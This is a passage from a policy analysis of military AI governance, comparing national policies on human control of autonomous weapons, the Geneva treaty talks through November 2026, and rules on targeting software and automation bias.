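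The government also has a good argument. Voters can remove a president, while Anthropic answers to its owners, and few people would want a company to be able to switch off a country's air defences during an attack. NSPM-11 addresses this concern by requiring contracts or other means to ensure that, without the government's knowledge and approval, no company can disable, degrade or substantially change an AI system troops depend on. It also directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly violate its policies, though agencies can grant waivers of up to a year.

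Crowell & Moring read this as an order to drop companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum's wording is less explicit, since a company could restrict use by contract without having any power to shut the system down. But after what happened to Anthropic, a supplier would take a considerable risk by relying on that difference.

### What other governments ask of a person

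Other governments have published less detail than the United States, and most of them describe the human role in general terms.

| Country | What the policy asks of a person |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | "Context-appropriate" involvement, through live supervision or limits set beforehand |
| China | Control over the weapon, including the ability to stop it |
| Russia | Human control, in whatever form each state chooses |
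| Israel | Human judgment over the use of force; an officer's approval for each recommendation from targeting software |
| Ukraine | In most current drones, a pilot's choice of target before the software takes over |

The United Kingdom's 2022 policy on defence AI allows weapons that identify, select and attack targets as long as a person is suitably involved. Setting the weapon's limits in advance can be enough, so a British officer could meet the requirement by defining an area, a time and a type of target, without monitoring the weapon afterwards. This would be sensible on a warship, but over a town it would depend on how tightly the officer had set the limits.

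China proposed in 2022 to prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described by five features: they are lethal, operate entirely without human intervention, can't be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately and can evolve beyond what people expect. If a weapon must have all five features to count, the ban would cover almost nothing, because armies have little use for a weapon they can't stop. On that reading, a drone that hunted for people by itself would be acceptable if it had a working abort button.

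Russia accepts in UN papers that people should keep control of autonomous weapons, but it insists that states decide how, and that direct control is only one option. A rule that left states this much choice would be difficult to break.

Israel's stated policy on targeting software is stricter than the British, Chinese or Russian positions on weapons. It requires an independent examination of each target as well as an officer's approval. But the quality of that examination depends on the time and evidence that commanders provide, and the public version of the policy doesn't specify either.

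In Ukraine, a pilot still chooses what most drones attack, but the government hasn't committed to keeping it that way. Mykhailo Fedorov, then the country's digital minister, said in 2023 that fully autonomous drones were a logical and inevitable next step. Ukraine has strong reasons to take that step because it is short of soldiers and faces constant jamming.

Two of these countries could use identical drones in the same way yet describe the human role differently. None of the public policies specifies a minimum time for review, the evidence a reviewer must see or the share of errors reviewers should catch.

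### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. A group of governmental experts took over the work in 2017. Decisions require consensus, so any state can block one. The main military powers stay in the talks because they cannot be outvoted, but the most reluctant of them determines how far the talks can go.

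The ICRC proposes that states prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly or whose effects the user can't adequately predict, and restrict all others. The ban on unpredictable weapons is partly about trust, because someone who can't predict what a weapon will do has no basis for deciding how far to rely on it.

In September 2026 the expert group discussed the latest version of a text that its Chair had been revising since 2024. The drafts also divide weapons into two groups. States would give up weapons that can't comply with humanitarian law and would keep "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over the rest. The drafts would protect the people in the town much less than the ICRC's proposal would, because the versions discussed up to 2025 contained no general ban on targeting people. A government that believed its drone could tell fighters from residents would be free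 to use it.

The scope of the text matters as much as the duties it imposes. If the final instrument follows the Chair's distinction between an identified formation and a category of objects, it would cover a swarm told to attack any tank, but not one sent after a known column of tanks.

The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended early on 21 November 2026. It gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted a binding treaty finished by the end of 2026. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible, A News reported. The ICRC regretted that states had missed the chance to begin negotiating one immediately.

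Both reactions are fair. After more than a decade of discussion, the experts now have a mandate to produce an instrument. But they could spend two years writing good rules and then find that one government will accept them only as a voluntary declaration.

Most states want more than this. In October 2026, 163 of them supported a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations. The Assembly votes by majority, so opponents can't block its resolutions, but the resolutions aren't binding. The Congressional Research Service counts only about 30 countries that have called for an outright ban, so many of the 163 presumably want regulation.

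The opponents include some of the countries most likely to use the weapons. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against a similar resolution in the same committee in November 2025. Russia and Israel have argued that existing humanitarian law is enough. India, which has usually abstained or voted no, considers binding rules premature. The United States has argued since 2018 that automated identification could make strikes more accurate and reduce harm to civilians, and its officials have said it may be forced to develop these weapons if its competitors do.

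The argument that it is too early has some merit, because states could write definitions that new technology soon makes useless, as the difficulty with AI agents suggests. But waiting is risky too, because more armed forces may depend on the weapons under negotiation by the time the experts' mandate runs out. The US command is due to begin operating about a year before then, in October 2027.

Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, without the opponents, as states did with anti-personnel landmines. That treaty could prohibit more but would probably start without the United States or Russia. It might still influence them, for instance if allies refused to host certain weapons, but it wouldn't limit Russia's drones in Ukraine.

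### Rules on targeting aids and automation bias

Most of these rules concern weapons, and many do not cover targeting software, although officers use it to choose targets in all three recent wars.

| Rule | Legal force | Covers targeting software? | Treatment of over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Binding within the Pentagon | No | Training on limitations; clear displays |
| US targeting doctrine, April 2026 | Guidance for US forces | Yes | A warning against it |
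| NSPM-11 | Orders to US agencies | Yes | Training on limitations |
| Political Declaration | None | Yes | Training to reduce automation bias |
| UN expert group's drafts | None yet | No | Measures to reduce automation bias among operators |

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy comes closest to covering the whole problem. It applies to decision-support systems as well as weapons, and it asks states to train the people who use or approve military AI so that they understand its limits and are less prone to automation bias. The US State Department issued it in November 2023, and 58 states had endorsed it a year later, not including China or Russia. The declaration isn't legally binding, and nobody inspects the training that states provide.

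The UN drafts could eventually become binding, but their provision on automation bias would apply only to weapons that pick their own targets. The bias is at least as dangerous when a person has to approve each target, because that approval is supposed to be the safeguard. If the experts keep the present scope, an officer who supervises a drone swarm might receive training on the bias while an analyst who approves a list of houses as targets does not.

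Extending the scope to all targeting software would also be difficult. A program that sorts satellite pictures for a map office may later supply a target list, so international rules could reach every database an army owns, and states would object. A narrower rule could apply only when software nominates a particular person or object for attack. It would cover the Gospel, Lavender and some uses of Maven, but not the sorting of pictures for maps.

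Training is the usual remedy in these texts, perhaps because governments can agree to it without revealing how their systems work. The comparison of West Point cadets with the public couldn't show that training reduces automation bias, and training can't replace the footage or give an officer more than 20 seconds. States could instead promise to test their reviewers with planted errors, or to investigate a random sample of strikes and tell the analysts what the strikes hit. Directive 3000.09 already requires the Pentagon to collect data on weapons after their first operational tests, so requiring the same for the software that nominates targets would not be a big change.
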